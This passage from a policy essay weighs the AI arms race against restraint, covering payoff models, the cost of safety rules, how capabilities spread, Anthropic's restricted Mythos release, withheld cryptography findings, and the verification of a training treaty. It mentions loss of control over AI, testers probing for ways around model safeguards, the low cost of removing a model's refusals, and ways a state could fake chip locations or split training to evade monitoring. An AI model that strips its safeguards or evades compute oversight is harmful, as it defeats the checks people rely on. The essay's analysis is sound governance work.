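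| Own AI is three times as dangerous (*d* = 0.30) | Holding back always pays |

People disagree most about *h*. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied a value above 1. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. He said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Katzke and Futerman, who quote Compton, give the example of a state that cares only about its own survival, so that *h* is 1. If the state sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own AI and a 20 percent chance that China will otherwise build one, it builds its own.

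The inequality covers only one rival and one all-or-nothing decision, and it leaves out the benefits of AI, such as new medicines. It treats a rival that reciprocates as completely safe, although that rival might cheat. Whether anyone could detect the cheating is a separate problem. The inequality also favours racing by assuming that a country that goes ahead is certain to get there first, and that going ahead has no effect on how the rival behaves.

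### What safety rules cost the leader

Even if rivals make a halt too dangerous, a country might still be able to adopt ordinary safety rules without falling behind. The blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate what such rules would cost in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He looked at American bills that would make the largest developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help with hacking or biological weapons.

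Alexander estimated that the testing might cost a large company $25 million, a tenth of a percent of the at least $25 billion needed to train a model such as GPT-6. People who work in AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise the cost to about 1 percent, and he added another 1 percent for the rules that campaigners were likely to want next. He estimated that the United States had ten times China's computing power, so spending 2 percent more on each training run would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times.

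He also thought a tenfold advantage was worth one to two years. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, an extra 2 percent sets the leader back by three to six days.

Chip exports matter far more by this measure. Alexander cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, about 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and about twice as much if China could buy advanced chips openly. Some people who warned that safety rules would make the United States lose the AI race also supported selling China the chips.

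Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, agreed with most of these points but not with the conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (2025), he argues that rules slow an organisation by much more than their direct cost. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in its legal department, but he thinks the department slows the business by far more than that. Rules also tend to accumulate, and they may put off the ambitious young engineers laboratories want to hire.

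Alexander multiplied the direct cost by ten to account for some of this. But the multiplier comes from informal conversations, and Krishnan offers an analogy rather than a competing estimate. A better test would compare how long developers took to train and release models before and after a rule such as California's law of September 2025. It would have to measure training and release separately, because a company can test a finished model while it trains the next one. In that case the rule delays the finished model's release but takes away little of the company's lead.

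Krishnan's conclusion depends on what future one expects. If AI soon begins to improve itself and China is close behind, even a small delay could be disastrous, but if the American lead is large and durable, the rules do almost no harm. Alexander's estimate of a one- to two-year lead looks high, since Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 within six months. If the lead were only four months, a rule that delayed all work by two months would use up half of it.

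Some rules could lengthen the American lead. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, points out that limits on publishing research and sharing model weights would slow foreign developers more than American ones. Incident reporting and clearer liability need not slow anyone. Alexander adds that rules requiring companies to protect their weights from rogue AI would also protect them from Chinese spies. These points don't rebut the case against a long halt, which would delay American developers by months or years rather than days.

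### How a race can bring on what it is meant to prevent

The inequality treats the danger from each side's AI as fixed, but critics of racing argue that racing increases it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Testing also becomes much less useful, because a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop gains little from learning that its model is unsafe.

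Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study, and that such models may soon do much of the research themselves. Slowing AI would then slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept some of this. But many of the necessary precautions are laws, agreements and changes in institutions, which take time however capable the models are.

The case against racing has to show more than that a mutual race is risky. In the usual model of the race, each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the risks of a mutual race should reduce its value from 2 to 1. But 1 is still better than the 0 a country gets by holding back while its rival races, so each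 country should still race.

The choice would change if winning alone were worth less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it may well be worth less than it seems. Being one step ahead might not bring dominance if AI improves gradually, and a rival could catch up by stealing the winner's model or training on its answers. A rival that expected to lose might also sabotage the winner's data centres. If these possibilities bring the value of winning alone below 3, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

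Katzke and Futerman call that situation a trust dilemma and argue that it follows from the racers' own assumptions. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If a state that races alone gets 2 and the one it overtakes gets nothing, a state scores higher on average by holding back whenever the chance that its rival will also hold back exceeds one in nine. The result depends heavily on how much better mutual restraint is than winning, and a government that badly wants to dominate would score those outcomes differently.

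War is another danger. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would make a country dominant, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before it finishes building the system. They might use hackers or conventional missiles against data centres and hope to keep the war limited. The leader would be safe if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence would do, but then it would have no one to race. It might try to work in secret, but projects this large are hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold back from attacking because they expected to win, but then the race would be close and no country would have enough of a lead to slow down and be cautious.

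Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and attacking a country with nuclear weapons over its data centres would be extraordinarily risky. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. And Taiwan, which China claims, supplies much of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would add to a dispute that could already lead to war.

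Winning the race might not protect democracy either. Whoever controlled a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much easier. Rendall and colleagues also question whether the US government would use its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped, since the Trump administration has shown little interest in it.

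These objections change the earlier example. Suppose that a country which races gets there first only 70 percent of the time, and that its rival does otherwise. The expected loss from racing is then

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.166,

and holding back pays once the chance of reciprocation exceeds 35 percent, instead of 61. Add a 5 percent chance that the race starts a war as bad as the catastrophe, and the figure drops to 19 percent. A supporter of racing could answer that a rival left alone in front might start a war too, which would push the figure back up.

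### When governments misjudged their rivals

Governments have raced against rivals who were not seriously competing. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, because they feared a German one. But in 1942 the German authorities decided against an all-out effort because their scientists could not promise a weapon in time for the war. In November 1944 Allied investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around then because the German threat had gone. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945.

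The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1939, when Germany had some of the world's best nuclear physicists and nobody outside knew what they were doing. But by 1944 the Manhattan Project had become hard to stop, and the war with Japan provided another justification for it. This later history is more troubling for anyone who plans to race only until a rival's intentions become clear.

The fear of a "missile gap" was less justified. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence forecast that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States was ahead, but it went on to build 1,000 Minuteman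 missiles. The Soviet Union then spent years catching up, which began the race that Americans had imagined.

Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In 1949 American intelligence thought that the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in 1953. It tested one that August, with the help of secrets stolen from the Manhattan Project. A country that had held back because it expected four more years would have been caught off guard.

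Americans may be misjudging China now. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how many policymakers and think tanks in Washington treat AI as a contest with a single winner. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, calls the story that China is racing America to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His view fits China's purchasing records. Much of the lobbying on AI comes from technology companies, which know more about the technology than the officials they lobby and benefit if those officials fear falling behind.

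But China's aims could change quickly. Krishnan notes that its government has often put large sums into an industry once it saw a strategic opening, and that the founder of DeepSeek already believes in superintelligence. American policy could help persuade Beijing to race, and Americans would then be able to cite China's race as the reason for their own.

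## The case that hostile users make restraint more urgent

The case for racing is about states that can train frontier models themselves. Violent movements, lone attackers and most smaller states can't, so they depend on advanced models that others train. Advocates of restraint base their argument on this dependence. If no developer has made a model that can guide a beginner through building a biological weapon, no terrorist can rent, download or steal one. These users can't get anything better than the best model in existence, and when a developer builds a better one, it raises that limit for them too, after a delay.

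The objection that terrorists won't pause is therefore weaker than it sounds, because terrorists aren't training AI models themselves. Joy argued that the United States gave up biological weapons for similar reasons.

The ceiling isn't exact, because a user can get more out of an old model by connecting it to better tools or retraining it for one job. Small specialised models may also have dangerous abilities, and limits on the largest models wouldn't cover them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, a language model of the same year.

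Some people who want a halt for other reasons also use the supply argument. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, mainly fear that AI will escape human control. But they argue that a halt would also reduce misuse by malicious actors, so people who doubt the risk of losing control could still support one.

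### How capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown explain the delay with a simple model in which an AI system's performance depends on how much its developer spends on training. Over time, the same spending buys higher performance, because chips get cheaper and researchers find better algorithms. More developers can then afford a given level of performance (the access effect). The biggest spenders also get higher performance for their money, so they keep reaching new abilities first (the performance effect).

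Suppose that efficiency quadruples every year. A capability that takes $1 billion to train today will take $250 million next year and about $63 million the year after. By then the leader's $1 billion will buy what would cost $16 billion today. More generally, if efficiency improves by a factor of *g* a year, a developer with 1/*k* of the leader's budget reaches each capability

log *k* / log *g*

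years after the leader. With *k* = 16 and *g* = 4, that is two years.

Real figures for image recognition fit this pattern. Pilz and colleagues report that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the necessary computation every nine months. At those rates, the cost of a given result falls about 3.6-fold a year, or 160-fold in four years. Training one standard image classifier cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold drop.

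If training costs fall 3.6-fold a year, a $1 billion training run would still cost about $6 million four years later, far more than a lone attacker could pay. The low cost of Kimi K2.5 suggests that training costs for language models may be falling faster than this. Even so, small groups will get new abilities much sooner by using other people's models than by training their own.

The simple version of the model assumes that every developer benefits equally from better methods. But the leading companies have become more secretive, so their methods take longer to reach other developers, spreading through leaks, departing employees and independent rediscovery. Publishing an AI model's weights removes that delay at once. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less.

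### The falling price of use

The cost of using a model of a given ability also falls quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study of the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

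This price covers running a finished model, not training one. A low price doesn't help someone who can't get access to the model, and it hardly matters to a lone attacker with a free chatbot account. It matters more to a hacker who wants to attack thousands of networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's simulated network takeovers cost $168 each, and a 13-fold drop would cut that to $13. None of the five tests measures hacking, though, so the price of an attack may fall at a different rate.

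Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, they will get cheaper fastest in the first months, when defenders are least ready for them.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one analysis in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another. The $1,000 task would cost $41 after a year at the faster rate and about $310 at the slower one.

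### What a six-month delay buys

Suppose that a capability appears at the frontier in month 0 and reaches hostile users in month 8, through the models of developers who follow the leaders. If the leading developers stop training for six months just before month 0, the delay for hostile users depends on how much the followers rely on the frontier. If all of the followers' progress comes from copying the leaders' models and methods, the capability reaches hostile users in month 14. If half of it does, the capability reaches them in month 11. If none of it does, the date stays at month 8.

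A pause also delays defenders' access to the model. The table compares a pause with a restricted release, in which the developer finishes the model on time but shares it only with defenders for the first six months. Both measures are assumed to slow followers equally.

| Restraint | Followers' dependence | Defenders get the capability | Hostile users get it | Defenders' head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
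| None | Any | Month 0 | Month 8 | 8 months |
| Six-month training pause | Whole | Month 6 | Month 14 | 8 months |
| Six-month training pause | Half | Month 6 | Month 11 | 5 months |
| Six-month training pause | None | Month 6 | Month 8 | 2 months |
| Six-month restricted release | Whole | Month 0 | Month 14 | 14 months |
| Six-month restricted release | Half | Month 0 | Month 11 | 11 months |
| Six-month restricted release | None | Month 0 | Month 8 | 8 months |

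In this example, a training pause never lengthens the defenders' head start and usually shortens it. But it gives defenders up to six more months before anybody has the capability, which they can use for work that doesn't require the new model, such as installing existing software updates or getting every supplier of genetic material to check its orders. A restricted release suits work that needs the model, such as finding the flaws it could exploit.

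Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users the "critical period". The benefit of extending it depends on how often attacks happen. If a new kind of biological attack would succeed once a decade on average, keeping it out of reach for six more months has about a 5 percent chance of preventing one. Hackers attack every day, so keeping a powerful new tool from them for six months would prevent a lot of harm.

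Nobody knows how much the followers depend on the leading AI developers. If the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude learned a lot from it, they may depend heavily on the leaders. But a laboratory that trains competitive models with little computation probably has good methods of its own.

### Project Glasswing

The clearest test of a restricted release began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic said it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave the model to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to less careful developers.

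On 22 May, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model.

Repairs to open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers, went more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to these projects, and the maintainers had fixed 75. Some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write repairs. These figures were early, since the industry usually allows 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw's details.

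On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that many other AI companies will have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027.

A week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarks on how quickly the company went, in nine weeks, from finding no safeguards sufficient to offering a public version. The public model, Claude Fable 5, passes most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, as it does when somebody appears to be copying its abilities. Defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards. Anthropic said outside testers had found no general way around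 the safeguards, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

In mid-June the US government imposed its own restraint by banning foreign nationals from using either model, citing security concerns, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government relaxed the controls about two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). The suspension kept the models from possible attackers, but it also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for.

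In his June essay, Amodei proposed a more regular procedure, in which outside experts would have to test the largest models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. This would restrain release rather than training, so Amodei also wants strong security standards for the weights of finished models. He accepts that stricter measures may become necessary, perhaps soon.

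### How well defenders used the time

The public record shows few repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 flaws in Anthropic's public list in early November, only 217 of them labelled "fixed". Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 flaws to the list but only 15 repairs. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

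Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the count by VulnCheck, which sells security information, covers only part of the project, the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports itself. Outsiders can't count the repairs that Microsoft or Cisco quietly makes to its own products. Companies fixing their own code also seem to work much faster than volunteers. In three weeks that spring, Anthropic's business customers used one of its ordinary public models to repair more than 2,100 flaws.

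The head start lasted several months, since the best open-weight models were still behind Mythos Preview at hacking in October. Large software companies appear to have used that time well, but many volunteer projects ended up with a longer list of known flaws and no more people to fix them. Finding a flaw early achieves very little if nobody fixes it before attackers get a similar model. Paying maintainers, or sending them tested fixes along with the reports, might have helped more than finding another 10,000 flaws.

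### The withheld cryptographic findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They showed a different kind of restraint in how they disclosed this, first telling the US government and consulting it about what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not name the affected algorithms and will not publish their methods.

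The two companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes a notice in which the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", but three US agencies said in a joint statement the same day that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

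In this case the companies are withholding knowledge as well as a model. As part of the delay, they plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and they urge everyone else to hurry too. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers connected with Los Alamos National Laboratory, had anticipated something like this a year earlier. Their paper, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, used codebreaking as an example. They noted that AI can try thousands of ideas cheaply, and that for some problems it is easy to check whether an idea works. They estimated that generating and testing a thousand new algorithms for factoring, the problem behind some widely used encryption, would cost a few hundred dollars.

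The secret is hard to keep because two laboratories found weaknesses independently within a few months, and a third with a similar model may well do the same. The companies acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs". Others can also learn from the announcement that there is something to find, although it leaves out the names of the algorithms, which makes the search harder.

If a Chinese or other laboratory is only a few months behind, it could find the weaknesses before most organisations have changed their systems. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, with plenty of money and engineers, expect to need until 2027 to change theirs. Changing systems also doesn't protect old messages. If the weaknesses affect encryption rather than only digital signatures, anyone who has recorded encrypted traffic might eventually read it.

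If knowledge of weaknesses in widely used cryptography is restricted, the Iranian or Chinese government would see an American intelligence agency learning about them before everyone else. That agency spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones.

### Which restraint each objection affects

Critics of the supply argument say that defenders need frontier AI too, that a pause would let those who are behind catch up, and that existing models are good enough for many attacks. The strength of each objection depends on the form of restraint.

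| Form of restraint | "Defenders need it too" | "Followers will catch up" | "Existing models suffice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | Strong, since nobody gets the new model | Strong if one company or country pauses alone | Strong |
| Sharing a finished model only with defenders | Applies to defenders left out | Weak, since training continues | Strong |
| Releasing a hosted model with safeguards | Weak, though safeguards block some honest work | Weak | Weaker, since developers can also improve safeguards on their older hosted models |
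| Keeping weights private | Applies to defenders who need a private copy | Weak, since followers get less to copy | Strong, since nobody can recall weights already published |
| Withholding findings | Applies to defenders who can't check their own systems | Moderate, since others may rediscover them | Strong, since most attacks use known flaws |

#### Defenders need frontier AI too

The cryptographic findings are good evidence for this objection. The weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed, so a hostile state might already have known about them. If Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped training a year earlier, defenders might still be unaware of them. The same is true of a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

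A restricted release avoids much of this problem but leaves many people out. Anthropic has written that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but by June it had admitted only about 200 organisations. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals who apply. The company now has to tell real security researchers from impostors, and strict checks will turn away some small firms and foreign defenders with good reasons to apply.

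The slow pace of repairs weakens the objection somewhat. If maintainers already have thousands of known flaws to fix, a few months without a better tool for finding more could let them catch up. A model that writes reliable repairs would help them more than such a tool, and many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write repairs.

In biology, much of the useful defensive work, such as screening orders, doesn't require the best model. Pilz and colleagues also warn that a better model might not help with the hardest part of defence, since even a very capable one may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A pause would therefore hurt defenders less in biology than in computer security.

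#### Followers may close the gap

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up. After that, the most capable models hostile users could obtain would be that company's. If it also published its models' weights, violent movements could end up with better models than if a cautious leader had continued development and released little.

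A longer pause would also let many more companies and governments afford to match the old frontier. With efficiency quadrupling every year, the cost of doing so would fall 16-fold over a two-year pause, from $1 billion to $63 million. Pilz and colleagues think a coordinated pause works only while few developers have the capability, and that a long one would need global coordination and strict oversight of compute.

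The leaders' research may help make training cheaper, in which case a pause would also slow the fall in costs. Followers also couldn't overtake paused leaders just by copying them, and would have to do more original research, which is slower and more expensive. They might therefore close most of the gap quickly and then take much longer to get ahead, though nobody has tested this.

A developer that limits release but keeps training doesn't lose its lead in this way. It may lengthen the lead, because competitors without access to the model can't train on its answers. But it gives up sales, and a rival that releases a similar model without such limits can take its customers.

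#### Existing models are enough for many attacks

Older models were enough for Boko Haram's fighters and for the AI-assisted attacks that British officials reported in November, and limits on new models would not remove the old ones.

Generous and colleagues go further, writing that preventing access to what AI can offer "seems impossible at the moment". They cite brittle safeguards, open-weight models and foreign releases. All three problems remain, which is a good reason to spend money on defence whatever happens in frontier AI development. But even if nobody can prevent access, it may still be months away, and most of the case for restraint depends on what people do in that time.

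In the same paper, they wrote that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of society. The most dangerous help, if AI ever provides it, would come from models built after November 2025. A developer could accept that restraint won't protect a village from a Boko Haram raid tomorrow and still decide not to build or release a model that would make it much easier to start an epidemic.

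## Whether agreements could bind rival states and contain armed groups

Most campaigners for a halt in AI development want rival countries to stop together. Scott Alexander complains that their critics keep arguing against a unilateral pause instead. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), an imaginary dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter suggests that America and China negotiate a pause that each could verify. The opponent replies that a unilateral pause would let China win, and repeats this after every clarification.

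Alexander quotes real campaigners to show that his supporter is typical. The activist group PauseAI wants a treaty that China also signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, wants major powers to declare themselves willing to stop, in large enough numbers that no country falls behind by agreeing. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

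Alexander's opponent is easy to refute because he never gives a reason. A stronger opponent would raise Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 worry that China might not stop developing AI and that compliance would be very hard to verify. Alexander takes this worry seriously. Much depends on whether inspectors could catch a secret training run. Good inspection would also make rivals more likely to reciprocate, and the case for restraint often depends on that.

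### Checking a limit on training

Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit that wants a halt. The United States and China would run an executive council and bring in other countries over time. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

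These limits are strict enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, though people could keep using existing models. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to reach each threshold if every chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
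|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 128 | 2 days | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

A large data centre could break the limit in a single night, so occasional visits would not be enough.

Inspectors would start by counting chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centres because only a few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors could record the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. Inspections could begin at once if governments allowed them.

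Servers around the world could also check the location of new chips remotely by sending them signals and timing the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. But each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Counting also misses chips smuggled or hidden before the count began.

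Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a register of its jobs, and inspectors could check enough entries to be sure that the remaining time is too short for a forbidden run. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a forbidden run would take up about 0.3 percent of the available chip time over 90 days, so the register would have to account reliably for the other 99.7 percent.

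Inspectors could check the entries by repeating a sample of the jobs and comparing the results. The inspected country would not want its rival to keep its code, so the jobs would have to be rerun in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Measuring the chips' power use is less intrusive, but a state that expects it could disguise a training run.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot mostly sends and receives text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The group could then run a chatbot but couldn't join a larger training run. But 128 chips could pass 10^24 operations by themselves in about seven months, so this method would work better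 with a higher limit than the draft treaty sets.

Engineers could also put a secure processor beside each chip to save copies of its memory and control its connections. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that one version might take less than two years to design and test, and could then be added to existing chips. Most of the methods they described needed years of further research. They thought physical access could often substitute for missing technology, but inspectors with enough access to be certain may also see military and trade secrets.

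### Finding what a country has not declared

Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by tracking purchases, smuggling networks and electricity use, and could ask for inspections of suspicious sites. A site with 100,000 chips would be hard to hide, but one with 1,000 could reach the forbidden threshold in a month while drawing roughly a megawatt or a little more, which is normal for a factory. A state might also link 63 groups of 16 chips, with each group small enough to escape monitoring. Slow connections would make this less efficient, but researchers keep getting better at training models across many sites.

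A secret project may be easier to detect through its people than through its chips, because it needs engineers and any of them might talk. If each of 200 engineers had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one would. With 20 engineers, the chance falls to 18 percent. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well and apply to many kinds of violation. These methods would work less well in a country that punishes informants' families.

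Better training methods would weaken the limit even if everybody obeyed it. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 operations in two years' time would achieve as much as one of 9 × 10^24 operations today, which is more than Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This restriction is probably the treaty's weakest part, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, and researchers could test many ideas on a computer small enough to be legal.

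Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and that the United States would give up its lead by signing. They think a deal between the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up. The treaty would therefore use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join, and allow members to disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

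### What small groups would keep

The treaty would do little about AI that violent movements already have. A group could run Moonshot's Kimi K2 on sixteen H100 chips without anyone monitoring it, because the chips have enough memory for a model with about 1.3 trillion parameters at one byte each. Removing a model's refusals would not need approval either, because it takes far less than 10^22 operations. Lone attackers could keep using chatbots and small downloaded models.

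The largest open-weight models would be somewhat easier to control. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 38 chips, so it would have to run in a monitored facility, where inspectors might notice a company selling access to a version without safeguards. The treaty would mostly limit how much the models available to armed groups could improve.

### Showing that a country is holding back

Inspectors can report what a country's data centres are doing now, but its rivals also want to know what it will do later. Patell and Guest (2026) study a related problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They use "restraint" to mean a promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries, even if it could. They do not use it to mean slowing AI development. A rival that disbelieved the promise might attack before the AI was ready.

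Promises are easy to give, so a country can make its own more believable by setting up a penalty for breaking them. For example, it might commit publicly so that voters and allies would punish its leaders for going back on the promise. The promise is credible only if the expected punishment outweighs the gain from breaking it.

Patell and Guest see two difficulties in holding countries to promises about powerful AI. First, if the AI made a country dominant, that country could gain enormously by breaking its promise, and others might be too weak to punish it. Second, intentions can change, because governments change and power may tempt even people who promised sincerely. An aggressive government could also behave well until it had the AI and then do as it liked.

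The problem is easier if rivals are uncertain. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that AI can bring dominance, a 50 percent chance that the United States would achieve it first, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then threaten China's survival. They would put the danger at 12.5 percent. A signal that lowered only the last figure to 30 percent would reduce the danger to 7.5 percent, which might be enough to prevent a war. Patell and Guest suggest, among other measures, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how models behave.

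A country can more easily show that it has halted training than that it has good intentions. An honest country gives up some secrecy when it opens its data centres to inspectors, but a country with a forbidden project would also risk discovery. Agreeing to inspections is therefore evidence of compliance, especially if the visits continue for years. A government could start with a weaker step, such as disclosing how many chips its companies own.

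### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states use threats to restrain their rivals. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that if one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

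The sabotage could begin with spies or insiders who secretly damage a training run. If that failed, a rival might openly hack the data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make these steps clear in advance, build data centres away from cities, and use inspections to reduce misunderstandings. They also want states to keep advanced chips and model weights from terrorists.

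This proposal needs less trust than a treaty, since each country relies on its own ability to sabotage its rivals. But under nuclear deterrence, countries threaten to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage would have to come before the danger was visible, based on intelligence about a rival's progress, and countries have not agreed on how much progress would justify it.

False alarms would be common if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose a rival has a dangerous project in 5 percent of years, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90 percent of those years and in 5 percent of the others. They would raise a correct alarm in 4.5 percent of all years and a false one in 4.75 percent, so more than half of the alarms would be false. A country that bombed a data centre after a false alarm could start a war.

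Even limited sabotage might look like preparation for something worse, particularly if it cut power to a city or a military base. Rivals would also hide and disperse their chips in response, making later inspections harder. Patell and Guest note that specialists disagree sharply about how likely a preventive war is, with Hendrycks and his coauthors at the high end. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for carefully designed deterrence but put more weight on cooperation.

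### Whether hostile states always cheat

People who think China would break an AI treaty can point to the Soviet Union. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and stockpiling them. Soon afterwards it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme and set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

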